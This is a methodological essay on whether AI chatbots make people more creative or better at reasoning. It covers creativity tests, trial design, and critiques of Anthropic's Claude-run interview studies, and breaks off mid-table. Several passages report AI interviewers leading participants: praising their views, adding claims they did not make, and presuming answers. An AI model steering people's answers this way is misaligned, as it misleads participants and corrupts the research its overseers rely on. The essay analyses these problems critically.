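# Do AI chatbots make people more creative or better at reasoning? What users say, and how it could be tested

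## What it means to say that AI improved someone's thinking

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft texts, look for ideas, check arguments, write code and talk problems through. Many users say this has made them more creative or helped them think better, and others say it has made them mentally lazy. Researchers call statements like these, which people make about their own abilities, work or improvement in interviews or on questionnaires, self-reports. Psychologists had been comparing self-reports of ability with test results for about a century before chatbots arrived, so the new claims can be checked against a good deal of earlier research.

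Most researchers count an idea as creative if it is both original and appropriate to the task, which rules out ideas that are merely odd. Reasoning means drawing the conclusions that follow from the information at hand. A chatbot could improve one without improving the other.

### Four claims in one remark

Suppose a copywriter at an advertising agency says, "ChatGPT has made me more creative." She may mean any of these:

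- Her work is better while she has the chatbot at hand. This is her assisted performance.
- She can do more than she used to with the chatbot switched off. This is her unaided ability.
- Her ideas add something to what other people are producing. This is a matter of idea diversity, or how different the ideas of a whole group are from one another.
- She enjoys the work more, or feels more able to do it.

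None of these guarantees another. Her slogans may improve because the chatbot writes the best parts, in which case she would write no better than before without it. Copywriters at rival agencies may be making similar requests and getting similar slogans. She may enjoy the work even if both are true.

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) describe an experiment in which one use of AI improved some of these outcomes and worsened others. They randomly assigned 486 people to five groups and asked them for new uses for car sensors. One group worked alone, and each of the others had a chatbot that worked differently: one rewrote participants' ideas on its own, one only asked them questions, one offered suggestions, and one had its ordinary settings. Car industry experts rated the quality of the ideas, software measured how similar the ideas were to one another,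 and participants reported how far they felt the ideas were their own. The rewriting chatbot raised quality substantially, but the ideas became more alike and people felt less ownership of them. The questioning chatbot also raised quality, without making the ideas more alike or reducing people's sense of ownership. A participant in the rewriting group could therefore have been right that the AI improved her idea, even though it made the group's ideas less varied.

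The copywriter is the best judge of her own enjoyment, but her testimony is weaker evidence for the other three claims. She can't see the slogans she would have written alone, she may rarely work without the chatbot, and she doesn't know what her rivals are drafting.

One objection is that unaided ability hardly matters if the chatbot is always there. On the extended-mind view, which treats notebooks and software as possible parts of a person's thinking, the copywriter together with her chatbot may be the thinker whose creativity counts. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skill, takes no position on whether tools can be part of a person's thinking. It still assesses the person and the pair separately, because the pair can perform better while the person loses the capacity to supervise or replace the machine.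 That seems right for practical purposes, since somebody has to notice when the chatbot is wrong, and a person who does well only by relying on correct answers from it is no help with that.

### What would have happened without the AI

To say that ChatGPT made the copywriter more creative is to compare how she does now with how the same woman would be doing now had she never used it. That second state of affairs is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because she did use it. What she has instead is an impression of herself before and after, and the change she notices has two parts:

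$$\underbrace{\text{now} - \text{before}}_{\text{what she notices}} = \underbrace{(\text{now} - \text{now without AI})}_{\text{effect of the AI}} + \underbrace{(\text{now without AI} - \text{before})}_{\text{change that would have come anyway}}$$

Someone who has used a chatbot for three years may notice by introspection that her thinking has improved, but she can't tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot. She is also three years older, has had three more years of practice at her trade, and may have new clients who give her more freedom. If she is comparing herself with her first year of using the chatbot, some of the improvement since then comes from newer and better models rather than from any change in her.

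The standard for originality can also change over time. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer on creativity tests, but became one of the most common within a decade. The same answer would have scored high for originality at first and earned no marks for it later.

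Using measurements instead of impressions does not solve this. Riva and colleagues describe a study of doctors who used an AI system to help detect adenomas, bowel growths that can turn cancerous. In examinations without the AI, the detection rate was 28.4% before the doctors began using the system routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study only observed them before and after, so changes in patients or workloads could also explain the drop.

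A randomised trial avoids this difficulty by estimating the AI's average effect across a group rather than its effect on any one person. Chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups differ, on average, only in whether they have it. The results of the group without it, called the control group, can then be used to estimate how the other group would have done without the AI.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives 200 people a test of coming up with ideas, without AI, and they average 46 points out of 100. She randomly assigns 100 of them to use a chatbot whenever they write for the next three months, and the other 100, the control group, to write without one. Then everyone takes a similar test, again without AI. The chatbot group averages 54 and the control group 50. A typical chatbot user who looks back sees a gain of 8 points and may well credit the chatbot with all of it.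 But the control group gained 4 points without a chatbot, perhaps because they had taken a similar test before. The effect of the AI is the difference between the groups at the end, 54 − 50 = 4 points.

Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how widely people's scores spread. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If that is 10 points in both groups, the effect size is

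$$d = \frac{54 - 50}{10} = 0.4$$

and researchers can compare it with results from tests marked on quite different scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that about 66% of the chatbot group beat the average of the control group, where 50% would do so if the chatbot had no effect. For a real figure to set beside it, Haase, Hanel and Gronau pooled 332 results on methods of enhancing creativity and found an average of 0.53 (as *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples), or 70% of the trained people ahead of the average untrained one. That average may flatter the methods. Sio, who gathered 169 studies of creativity training, warned that earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) had tended to overlook publication bias, the habit of publishing successes and shelving failures.

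In the invented trial, chance in who was assigned to which group will shift the difference between two groups of this size by a point or two, so a report should give the result as 4 points, plus or minus about 3. The 4 points is also an average. Using the chatbot may have raised some people's scores by 15 points and lowered others' by 5, and no one can tell from the trial which people gained and which lost.

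### Better work and lasting learning

The researcher in the example took the chatbot away before the final test. If she had let people keep it, the gap might have been far larger, but it would have measured something different. Riva and colleagues draw on older research on learning, which found that performance during practice is an unreliable guide to what people have learned. Conditions that raise performance during practice can impair retention (doing the thing again later) and transfer (doing it on a new kind of problem), and conditions that make practice harder can improve both. A student who has a chatbot outline her essay hands in a better essay, but we can't tell whether she can outline the next one herself until she tries.

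A withdrawal test measures people's unaided ability after a period of AI use. Sometimes an outage makes such a test possible. Riva and colleagues report that when a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents in stages, the number of issues they resolved per hour rose by 15% on average. They also report that the agents kept part of this gain during outages, presumably because they had learned something from the assistant. Assisted performance therefore doesn't always hide a loss of skill, but it can't show whether skill has grown or shrunk.

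Testing people a week after researchers remove the assistant gives better evidence about learning than testing them a minute after. A poor score on the immediate test may reflect annoyance or the need to adjust to working without the assistant, as Riva and colleagues note of one such experiment.

### How researchers measure creativity and reasoning

The oldest tests in common use measure divergent thinking, the production of many different ideas from one prompt. In the Alternate Uses Task, people have a couple of minutes to list uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Raters count the uses (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility), and score each use for rarity (originality). Olson and colleagues gave no points for a use that more than 10% of participants thought of, such as tying up hair with a rubber band, and three points for one that fewer than 1% thought of,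 such as flossing with it. Participants did not have to show that a use would work. Originality scores also depend on what other participants write, which is a problem for research on AI. If half the participants copy the same answer from a chatbot, it is no longer rare and they all lose points for it.

Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to avoid human marking. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, which takes most people about a minute and a half. A language model trained on billions of web pages represents each word as a list of numbers, a vector, such that words that occur in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the average distance between the first seven valid words, taken over all 21 pairs and multiplied by 100:

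$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

The list *arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body* scores 50, and *hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin* scores 95. The average is about 78, and people who took the test twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (a correlation of .73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But participants can raise their scores by deliberately choosing rare words, and the score can't measure usefulness because a list of nouns is neither useful nor useless. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) describes the task as one of the most widely used measures of human creativity but argues that novelty alone is not enough. Olson himself said in Popular Science's *Can a viral psychology test show how creative you are?* that it measures "just a small part of creativity".

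Convergent thinking, unlike divergent thinking, aims at a single best answer. Researchers usually measure it with the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words, such as *sense*, *courtesy* and *place*, and look for a fourth that goes with all of them (*common*). Each item has only one correct answer, according to *Influence of Analytic Processing on Divergent and Convergent Thinking Tasks*, so the test is easy to mark but doesn't measure the open-ended side of creative work. It also favours people who know a lot of English compounds.

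All of these are exercises. To judge real work, researchers use the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which everyone makes the same kind of thing, such as a poem or a collage, and experts in that field rate the results. *Relationships among creativity indices* calls the procedure time-consuming and taxing, yet valid. The ratings apply only to the field being judged. *Back to the Basics*, whose participants made abstract paintings in a laboratory, suggests that creativity in the visual arts may be separate from verbal creativity. When writers use AI, the experts see only the finished poem, so they cannot tell whether a writer reworked twenty suggestions or accepted the first.

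Idea diversity is a property of the whole set of poems, so rating poems one at a time can't capture it. Researchers turn each text into a vector, much as in the word task, and calculate how close the vectors are. Doshi and Hauser (2023), in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, had people write eight-sentence stories and compared each story with the average of all the others from the same group. If nine people write about sailors and one writes about a baker, the baker's story will differ most from the rest. It could also be the worst of the ten, because the measure doesn't account for quality. Wording can also distort the results. Olson and colleagues note that "do a collage" and a longer description of the same activity will get different scores, and that methods that ignore word order can't distinguish using a pen to "break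 a record" from using it to "record a break".

Reasoning tests have right answers. *Both Convergent and Divergent Thinking are Necessary for Creativity* (Kaufman, 2012) describes Raven's Progressive Matrices as a hallmark test of general intelligence. People see a grid of figures with one missing and choose the piece that completes the pattern, typically from eight. Other test items are small puzzles. Olson and colleagues asked how to time exactly 15 minutes with only a 7-minute and an 11-minute hourglass. The solution is to start both and begin timing when the 7-minute glass runs out. The other glass then has 4 minutes left, and turning it over when it empties adds 11 more. These tests leave out much of what people mean by thinking well, such as deciding which problem deserves attention or weighing conflicting evidence. They are also a poor measure of creativity. *The Relationship between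 Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, a meta-analysis of 112 studies, reports a correlation of .25 between the two, so a claim that AI has improved both someone's reasoning and their creativity needs a separate set of tests for each.

Scores on the short tests are only weakly related to creative achievement, meaning books published, inventions patented or prizes won. *Creative Achievement* (Bates, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Kim that found a correlation of .22 with divergent thinking and .17 with IQ. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) pooled 30 studies, most of them newer, and found a correlation of .16 with intelligence. If two people are picked at random, a correlation of .22 means that the one with the better divergent-thinking score will also have achieved more in about 57 cases out of 100, compared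 with 50 by chance. Karwowski and colleagues observe that an intelligence test takes minutes and a creative achievement takes years or decades, which leaves a long time for opportunity and persistence to affect the result. The tests are still useful in a trial. Asking people to list uses for a brick can help a researcher find out whether a month with a chatbot leaves them with fewer ideas of their own, but not whether they will write better novels.

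### How well people judge their own ability

Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, combined 115 samples, totalling 36,833 adults who had rated their own intelligence and taken a standard test of it. The correlation was .30, which means that of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher test score about 60 times in 100. Patzl and colleagues reran the analysis in almost 5,000 defensible ways and found a significant positive correlation in 96% of them. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies that found a similar correlation of .33, about the same as for self-estimates of other abilities.

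People judged their skill with numbers most accurately. Patzl and colleagues suggest that daily life corrects these judgments, for instance when people split a restaurant bill. If that is the reason, self-reports about creativity are probably less accurate, because feedback on creativity is slow and opinions differ. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* partly supports this. In its first study, correlations between self-ratings and measured divergent thinking ranged from .15 to .31, and the higher figures came from people who had just done the task.

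A correlation between self-ratings and scores shows only whether the people who rate themselves higher also score higher. It would not change if everybody overrated themselves by 20 points. Calibration is how closely people's estimates match their measured performance. In the creativity study, most of the average errors were small, and most were underestimates, which is a reason not to assume that a self-report about AI must be too favourable.

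A larger problem is that the participants in these studies answered an easier question than the copywriter did. They said how able they were, while she said how much more able she is than she would otherwise have been, and what caused the difference. The closest thing to evidence on comparisons within one person comes from Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*. They had 32 people rank ten everyday objects by how well they expected to do at finding uses for each, and then tested them on all ten. Participants predicted how many uses they would find better than chance. So people have some insight into their own creative performance, at least when the tasks are short and they can compare them directly. The copywriter can't make a direct comparison, because she hasn't seen how able she would otherwise have been.

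## What users told an AI interviewer

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has collected many remarks like the copywriter's by having Claude conduct interviews. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first round of 1,250 typed interviews about AI at work, each 10 to 15 minutes long. A thousand of the participants came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists, and 125 were creatives, nearly half of them writers. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks online, but all of them had another main job.

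Researchers gave Claude the goals of the study, their hypotheses about each group and advice on interviewing. Claude drafted a plan, the researchers edited it, and Claude then followed it while improvising follow-up questions. Participants also answered ordinary survey questions.

Of the creatives, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it raised the quality of their work, so at least 29% said it saved time but didn't say it improved the work. Both figures are about work done with AI. Some of the time savings would be easy to verify. For example, a photographer said turnaround had fallen from 12 weeks to about 3, and dated orders could confirm this, but there is no similar record for quality. All 125 creatives said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, but one artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

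The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), is much larger. Claude interviewed 80,508 of its own users in 70 languages. It asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

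Eighty-one per cent said that AI had taken a step towards their vision, but that vision could be anything they wished for, so the figure doesn't show whether AI improved their thinking. Only 5.6% mainly wanted help with creative work and 8.4% with learning. Many more wanted to do their jobs better, organise their lives or have more free time. One German respondent wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher.

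The figure closest to the copywriter's claim is the 17.2% who described AI as a thinking partner or creative collaborator. This category combines creativity and reasoning. It probably undercounts the people who had used AI this way, because Claude gave each person only one label for what AI had done. Someone who brainstormed with a chatbot but talked mostly about the hours it saved would count under productivity, the largest category at 32%.

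In a separate analysis, Claude searched each whole interview for particular benefits and harms, and noted whether the person spoke from experience or about something they expected. These are six of the ten that Anthropic reports, as shares of all respondents:

| Benefit or harm | Raised it | From experience | As an expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Cognitive atrophy (thinking less, or losing skills, through reliance on AI) | 17% | 8% | 9% |
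| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Time saved | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Illusory productivity (time lost to checking, or to extra work) | 18% | 17% | 1% |

The 8% includes users who had seen atrophy in other people as well as those who had felt their own minds getting weaker. Teachers reported atrophy more often than any other group, at 24%, and Anthropic presumes that they had seen it in their students. Reports of learning also include what people had seen in others. One Australian parent had used AI to prepare teaching materials and cited their child's good school report as evidence.

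### Who took part

The invitation to the second study appeared as a pop-up in Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. Someone who had given up Claude that summer because she thought it was making her lazy would almost certainly have missed it. Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people who take part differ from those left out.

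Surveying only current users can produce a large error even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and it helps 60 of them. A year later, 50 of those 60 are still using it, along with 10 of the 40 it didn't help. A survey would then show that the chatbot helped 50 of the 60 current users, or 83%, when it helped only 60% of everyone who tried it. Interviewing 80,000 current users instead of 60 would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

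Selection bias almost certainly inflates the reported benefits. Its effect on the atrophy figure depends on which group the users are compared with. The figure is probably too low for everyone who has ever tried a chatbot, since some people who disliked its effect on them will have stopped using it. But it could be too high for the general public, many of whom have used chatbots too little to notice any effect. The 1,250 professionals were not all drawn from Claude's customers, but Anthropic warns that people from crowdwork platforms may be more positive about AI, or more experienced with it, than other workers. Selection can also distort randomised trials if people decline to join or withhold some of their tasks.

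### Hopes before fears

Claude asked about hopes first. Anthropic says this may have led people to dwell on the positive, and that some may have put less effort into the later questions, although it excluded those who didn't answer the question about concerns. The order may also have tied people's fears to their hopes. Someone who has just described wanting to learn faster, and was then asked what would go against that vision, is likely to name a fear about learning.

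The interview's structure matters because one of Anthropic's main findings is that hope and fear tend to occur in the same person. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. Anthropic responds that an overlap produced by the interview's structure would be about equally strong for every pair of benefit and harm, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the baseline. This shows that question order can't be the whole explanation, but not how much it added to each pair.

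The wording of the questions may matter more than their order. Claude asked what AI had already done towards people's hopes, but when asking about harm, it asked how AI *could* develop. Since only the first question was about experience, it isn't surprising that 91% of those who mentioned learning benefits had seen them, while 46% of those who worried about atrophy had seen it.

However, the other rows of the table suggest that wording doesn't explain all of this gap. People who complained about unreliable answers and illusory productivity were answering the same questions, and most of them spoke from experience. So atrophy is either less common than those harms or harder to notice. Someone can spot a false citation by looking it up, but people notice a lost skill only when they have to work without AI, which active users may seldom do. A withdrawal test could distinguish these two possibilities,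 which an interview can't do.

### When an AI company's product asks about AI

In 1959 the psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term "demand characteristics" for cues in a study that reveal which answer the researcher hopes for. Many participants give that answer because they want to be helpful. An AI interviewing people about the value of AI, on behalf of the company that sells it, is an obvious cue. Anthropic lists demand characteristics among the limitations of its first study.

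*“Yours is Better!”* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how strong the effect can be. The researchers showed 200 men in Bangalore, all university students or auto-rickshaw drivers, the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player and asked for an honest opinion on which looked better. Her phone was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 correctly said there was no difference. The bias was largest when a foreign researcher questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator, with 35 choosing her phone and 7 the other. When a local researcher questioned students, the split was 24 to 14, which could be chance.

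Dell and colleagues then made one of the videos visibly worse by greatly lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone as her own, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad video. When the foreign researcher said the bad video was running on her player, 27 of 50 preferred it. Among students, the number rose from 1 to 10.

These figures don't carry over to Claude's interviews, because the drivers were facing a stranger of higher social status and had no reason to care about video players, whereas Claude's users were typing in private about a tool they knew well. The bias probably runs in the same direction, though, and Claude's interviews contained cues that could produce it. *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, by the participant @austegard.com, reproduces a whole exchange. Claude introduced itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic and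 said at the end that the findings would help to build Claude. When the blogger wished for an AI "co-brain", Claude called this "a powerful vision" and asked for a time when working with AI had felt like a step towards it, which assumed that there had been one. The blogger nevertheless replied that AI had not yet helped in that way.

Anthropic describes the question as whether AI had *ever* taken such a step, which is more neutral wording. Claude adapted the wording to each conversation, so the 81% combines answers to somewhat different questions, some more leading than others.

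Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, observed a similar problem in a voice interviewer they built on an OpenAI model. It interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. When one student mentioned that companies might train new staff with AI simulations, the bot praised the examples and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", which the student hadn't said. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between encouraging people to talk and endorsing a view they haven't settled on, and found that the bot did both, often in the same turn. In Anthropic's first study, Claude knew the researchers' hypotheses, which created a further risk of steering. In many experiments, researchers reduce this risk by not telling interviewers the hypothesis.

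Some evidence suggests that users were not merely being polite. On average they raised 2.3 separate concerns. A South Korean user whose friendship had ended after they confided in Claude instead of the friend told Claude, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a further analysis of the same interviews, found that the people who reported the largest speedups were also more worried about losing their jobs to AI. If most of the answers were merely polite, the people who praised AI most should have been the least worried. But Claude also asked about concerns, which weakens this evidence, because an obliging participant would have supplied some.

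Demand characteristics have probably raised the reported benefits by an unknown amount. A researcher could estimate it by asking everyone the same questions but telling a random half that the interviewer came from an AI company and the other half that it came from a university.

### Claude as the judge of the answers

Anthropic had Claude sort the 80,508 transcripts because there were too many for people to read in a reasonable time. A model might interpret a vague remark about AI more favourably than a person would, which would make the reported benefits too high. It might also define a category oddly, which could make a figure too high or too low.

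Anthropic published the transcripts of its first study, so outsiders have been able to test how well a machine sorts this kind of material. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to search all 1,250 transcripts for ways AI can hide what a worker actually did. Two people then coded 50 of the transcripts without seeing the model's labels, and the model agreed with them on 83% and 86% of the judgments. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was a respectable 0.66 and 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

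For provenance, one of the five categories, it was only about 0.25. Provenance means whether workers can explain and stand behind something they made with AI, and the two human coders found it in more transcripts than the model did. So a model can do well overall and still badly miscount one category. "Cognitive partnership" and "cognitive atrophy" have similarly vague boundaries. Van Nuenen and colleagues tested a different model on different categories, so their result can't be used to judge how accurate Claude's 17% figures are. But it does show why a good average accuracy across all the labels wouldn't be enough to establish that those figures are right.

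### Setting the interviews against the logs

Anthropic made one comparison between how people described their use of AI and how people used it. It divides uses into augmentation, where the AI and user work on a task together, and automation, where the AI does the task. Of the professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In logged conversations with Claude, augmentation made up 47% of tasks and automation 49%.

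One reading is that people like to think of themselves as collaborating with AI when they are really handing work over to it. Anthropic allows for that, and for a more general gap between reported and actual behaviour. It also gives three explanations on which nobody need be mistaken:

- The professionals and the Claude users in the logs were different people.
- Users may rework Claude's output after the chat has ended, where the logs don't show it.
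- People may use different companies' chatbots for different kinds of task.

Another possible explanation, which Anthropic doesn't list, is that the 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks, so the two can differ even when every self-report is accurate. For example, three workers might each give a chatbot ten tasks. Two of them collaborate with it on six tasks each, and the third on two. Two of the three workers (67%) can then truthfully say that they mainly collaborate, although only 14 of the 30 tasks (47%) were collaborative.

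Anthropic writes that its data revealed a "gap between perception and practice", but this comparison is not enough to support that claim. Measuring such a gap requires interviews and logs from the same people. Anthropic says it plans something close to this with scientists who receive its research grants, comparing the hopes they express in interviews with their conversations with Claude.

Even if people's accounts matched the logs perfectly, that would confirm only how they use AI, not whether it improved their work. Anthropic acknowledges that the research was not experimental and so can't establish whether AI caused the gains people reported. It adds that the interviews capture a single moment, that the sample was mostly Western, and that other researchers might have found different themes in the same transcripts.

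### Human interviewers and AI interviewers

A human interviewer would have had some of the same problems. People can also influence the answers they get, as Dell and colleagues showed, and may make interviewees more embarrassed. Embarrassment matters here because 70% of the creatives in Anthropic's first study mentioned trying to manage how others judged their AI use. One fact-checker told Claude, "I don't tell anyone my process." People who hide their AI use from colleagues may admit more to a machine.

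Research so far modestly supports this idea. Five of the 15 students in a study by Zhang and colleagues said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) compared human and AI interviews about the use of AI in research. The AI interviews drew more candid remarks on sensitive subjects such as academic integrity, while the human interviews better captured cultural context and emotion.

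People may find an AI interviewer easier to talk to but give it shallower answers. One of Zhang's students said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." The bot asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said in only 4.9% of its 428 turns, and 27% of its turns were bare acknowledgments. When it did ask a question, it asked several at once more than a quarter of the time, although its instructions were to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. Anthropic's interviewer is a different system and may do better, but a remark like "AI helps me think" is of little use unless the interviewer asks for an example.

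In a pilot study of another system, *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 40 people to be interviewed by typed chat with either a trained human or an AI. The AI asked more questions per interview because it composed them much faster. According to a summary of earlier comparisons in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers but gather less rich material than experts. Quality also depends on the model. When Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 with the same instructions, the interviews lost focus and ran far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. All this research concerns how full or frank people's answers are. It doesn't show whether people give AI more credit when an AI interviews them, which is the most important question about Anthropic's figures.

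Anthropic called its second study the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted, and some professional qualitative researchers objected. In *We need to build a qualitative renaissance*, an article for market researchers, Thorpe writes that the announcement "has created controversy". Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that Claude collected qualitative data without carrying out qualitative inquiry. In their view, a good interviewer draws on her own life to understand what people mean, thinks about how her background affects what they choose to tell her, and can then explain this to readers. Claude has no such life to draw on or disclose.

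This objection is serious if the interviews are meant to show what it is like to be an illustrator whose clients now want AI images, but it has less force if they are meant to count how many users mention learning, since comparable questions matter more there. Cotter and colleagues also complain that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind Claude's follow-up questions in the second study. That affects the counts too, because outsiders can't judge how far the follow-ups steered people.

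### What interviews are good for

The interviews are still good evidence of what people value, because people know this about themselves better than anyone else does. Users who described AI as a thinking partner, a teacher or a source of emotional support repeatedly mentioned that it was patient, always available and didn't judge them. An Indian student whose professor teaches 60 people said, "I can ask AI anything, even at 2am". A researcher who had never heard this might test whether AI explains things better than a professor and miss the real benefit, which is that students ask questions they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

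Interviews also show details of how people use chatbots that a fixed-answer questionnaire would miss. Wuttke and colleagues give the example of three people who record the same position on immigration. One is thinking of housing shortages, another distinguishes between sustainable and excessive immigration, and the third absorbed the view from her family. People who say "AI makes me more creative" could differ as much. A music producer told Claude about asking chatbots for lists of interesting word pairings and trying them over an instrumental until one suggests a hook. The artist who put the split at 60% AI was letting it supply many of the concepts. Both might give the same answer on a questionnaire, and a trial that treated them as doing the same thing could average a gain with a loss.

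Some users distinguish between what they can do with AI and what they can do alone. A South Korean respondent got excellent grades with "AI's answers, not what I'd actually learned". A data quality manager compared the choice between getting answers from AI and being taught by it to studying a foreign language, where a translation app teaches you nothing but a tutor helps a great deal. Researchers could easily test this hypothesis by giving some people a chatbot that answers and others one that teaches, then measuring what each group can do alone.

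Among people in the skilled trades, 45% had experienced learning benefits from AI and only 4% had witnessed cognitive atrophy. More than half of students had experienced learning benefits, but 16% had noticed signs of atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people learn because they want to, and less in schools and universities, where it is more tempting as a shortcut. The same figures would appear if AI affected both groups equally but only students sat exams, where they would notice what they hadn't learned. To separate these explanations, researchers could enrol volunteers in a course, tell a random half that they will be graded, give a random half of each group a chatbot, and test everyone without it at the end. If Anthropic is right, the chatbot should help the ungraded group more.

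## Questionnaires on critical thinking and creativity

A fixed questionnaire avoids one weakness of Claude's interviews, because everyone answers the same questions, worded the same way. Researchers can also check which answers go together, for instance whether people who use AI more rate their own thinking lower. Much of this research concerns harm. Like the copywriter, someone who says that AI has weakened her thinking can't observe how well she would think if she hadn't used it. Her answer may still be more sincere than a boast about creativity, since people rarely gain anything by admitting to mental laziness.

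### Less effort or worse judgement

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked each person for three examples of real tasks they had done with AI, and kept 936 of them. In one, a nurse had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and then checked it against her hospital's guidelines.

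The researchers gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or looking for bias in data. Participants then said whether they had thought critically during each task, and answered yes for 59% of tasks. They also rated how much effort six mental activities took compared with working without AI, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". For every activity, most ratings were on the "less" side, with shares ranging from 55% for evaluating information to 79% for understanding and organising it.

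People who were confident that AI could do a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. The odds of a yes halved with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. For example, someone with a 60% chance of answering yes about one task would have about a 43% chance for a similar task on which she trusted the AI one point more. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in her own ability to do the task. Confidence in AI was less strongly linked to effort. The effort rating for evaluation differed by about 0.9 points between the lowest and highest confidence.

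Berger (2025), in *AI might already be warping our brains*, covered the survey for Fortune under a headline about critical thinking being left "atrophied and unprepared". The phrase appears only in the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise a 1983 essay on automation by Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that when machines handle all the routine work, their operators don't get the practice they need for when something goes wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's ability, and they write that their analysis does not establish causation.

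Lee and colleagues also list four things a report of less effort could mean. The person may have thought just as critically but found it easier with help. She may have handed the critical thinking over to the AI, or done less of it. Or she may have confused critical thinking with work in general, and ticked "less effort" because the whole job was easier. The researchers noticed some participants making this mistake, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer.

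Someone who really does less critical thinking may not be judging worse. Suppose an office worker uses a chatbot to correct spelling, which it nearly always gets right, and to find legal precedents, which it gets wrong one time in five. She sensibly trusts it on spelling and checks every precedent. Her colleague trusts it on precedents and rechecks the spelling. Both would tell a researcher that they check less when they are more confident in the AI. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the AI's answers were correct, so their survey can't distinguish the two workers.

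The participants' comments suggest that the sample included both kinds of worker. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and "knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty". Another believed that its information was always true. A salesperson with a daily quota had no time to check, and a marketing writer left the checking to colleagues. In a blog post, Microsoft Research says that people review AI's output more carefully when the stakes are higher, which would be a reasonable way to divide their attention. But Lee and colleagues worry that people who never practise on easy tasks will be out of practice for the hard ones, a prediction that only a withdrawal test could check.

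### Three explanations for one correlation

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) tried to relate AI use to how well people think. He used social media to recruit 666 people in the United Kingdom, 48% of whom had doctorates. His 23 questions covered their background, use of AI tools (including virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms), critical thinking, and cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid such as a shopping list or a phone. Participants answered most questions on a six-point scale from "never" or "strongly disagree" to "always" or "strongly agree". Some questions came from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test, but the full test has 50 items, more than twice as many as the whole questionnaire. The critical-thinking scores therefore probably depend largely on self-ratings.

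People who used AI more had lower scores. Gerlich gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, without explaining the difference. He then used mediation analysis, which divides an association between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't:

$$\underbrace{-0.42}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-0.25}_{\text{through offloading}} + \underbrace{-0.17}_{\text{direct}}$$

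On this analysis, about 60% of the association runs through offloading. Gerlich concludes that high AI use "negatively impacts critical thinking", mainly because people hand their thinking over to the tools. However, he questioned everyone only once, and as Riva and colleagues note, a design of this kind (called cross-sectional) doesn't establish causality. At least three explanations fit the correlation:

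| Explanation | Causal diagram | What a randomised trial would find |
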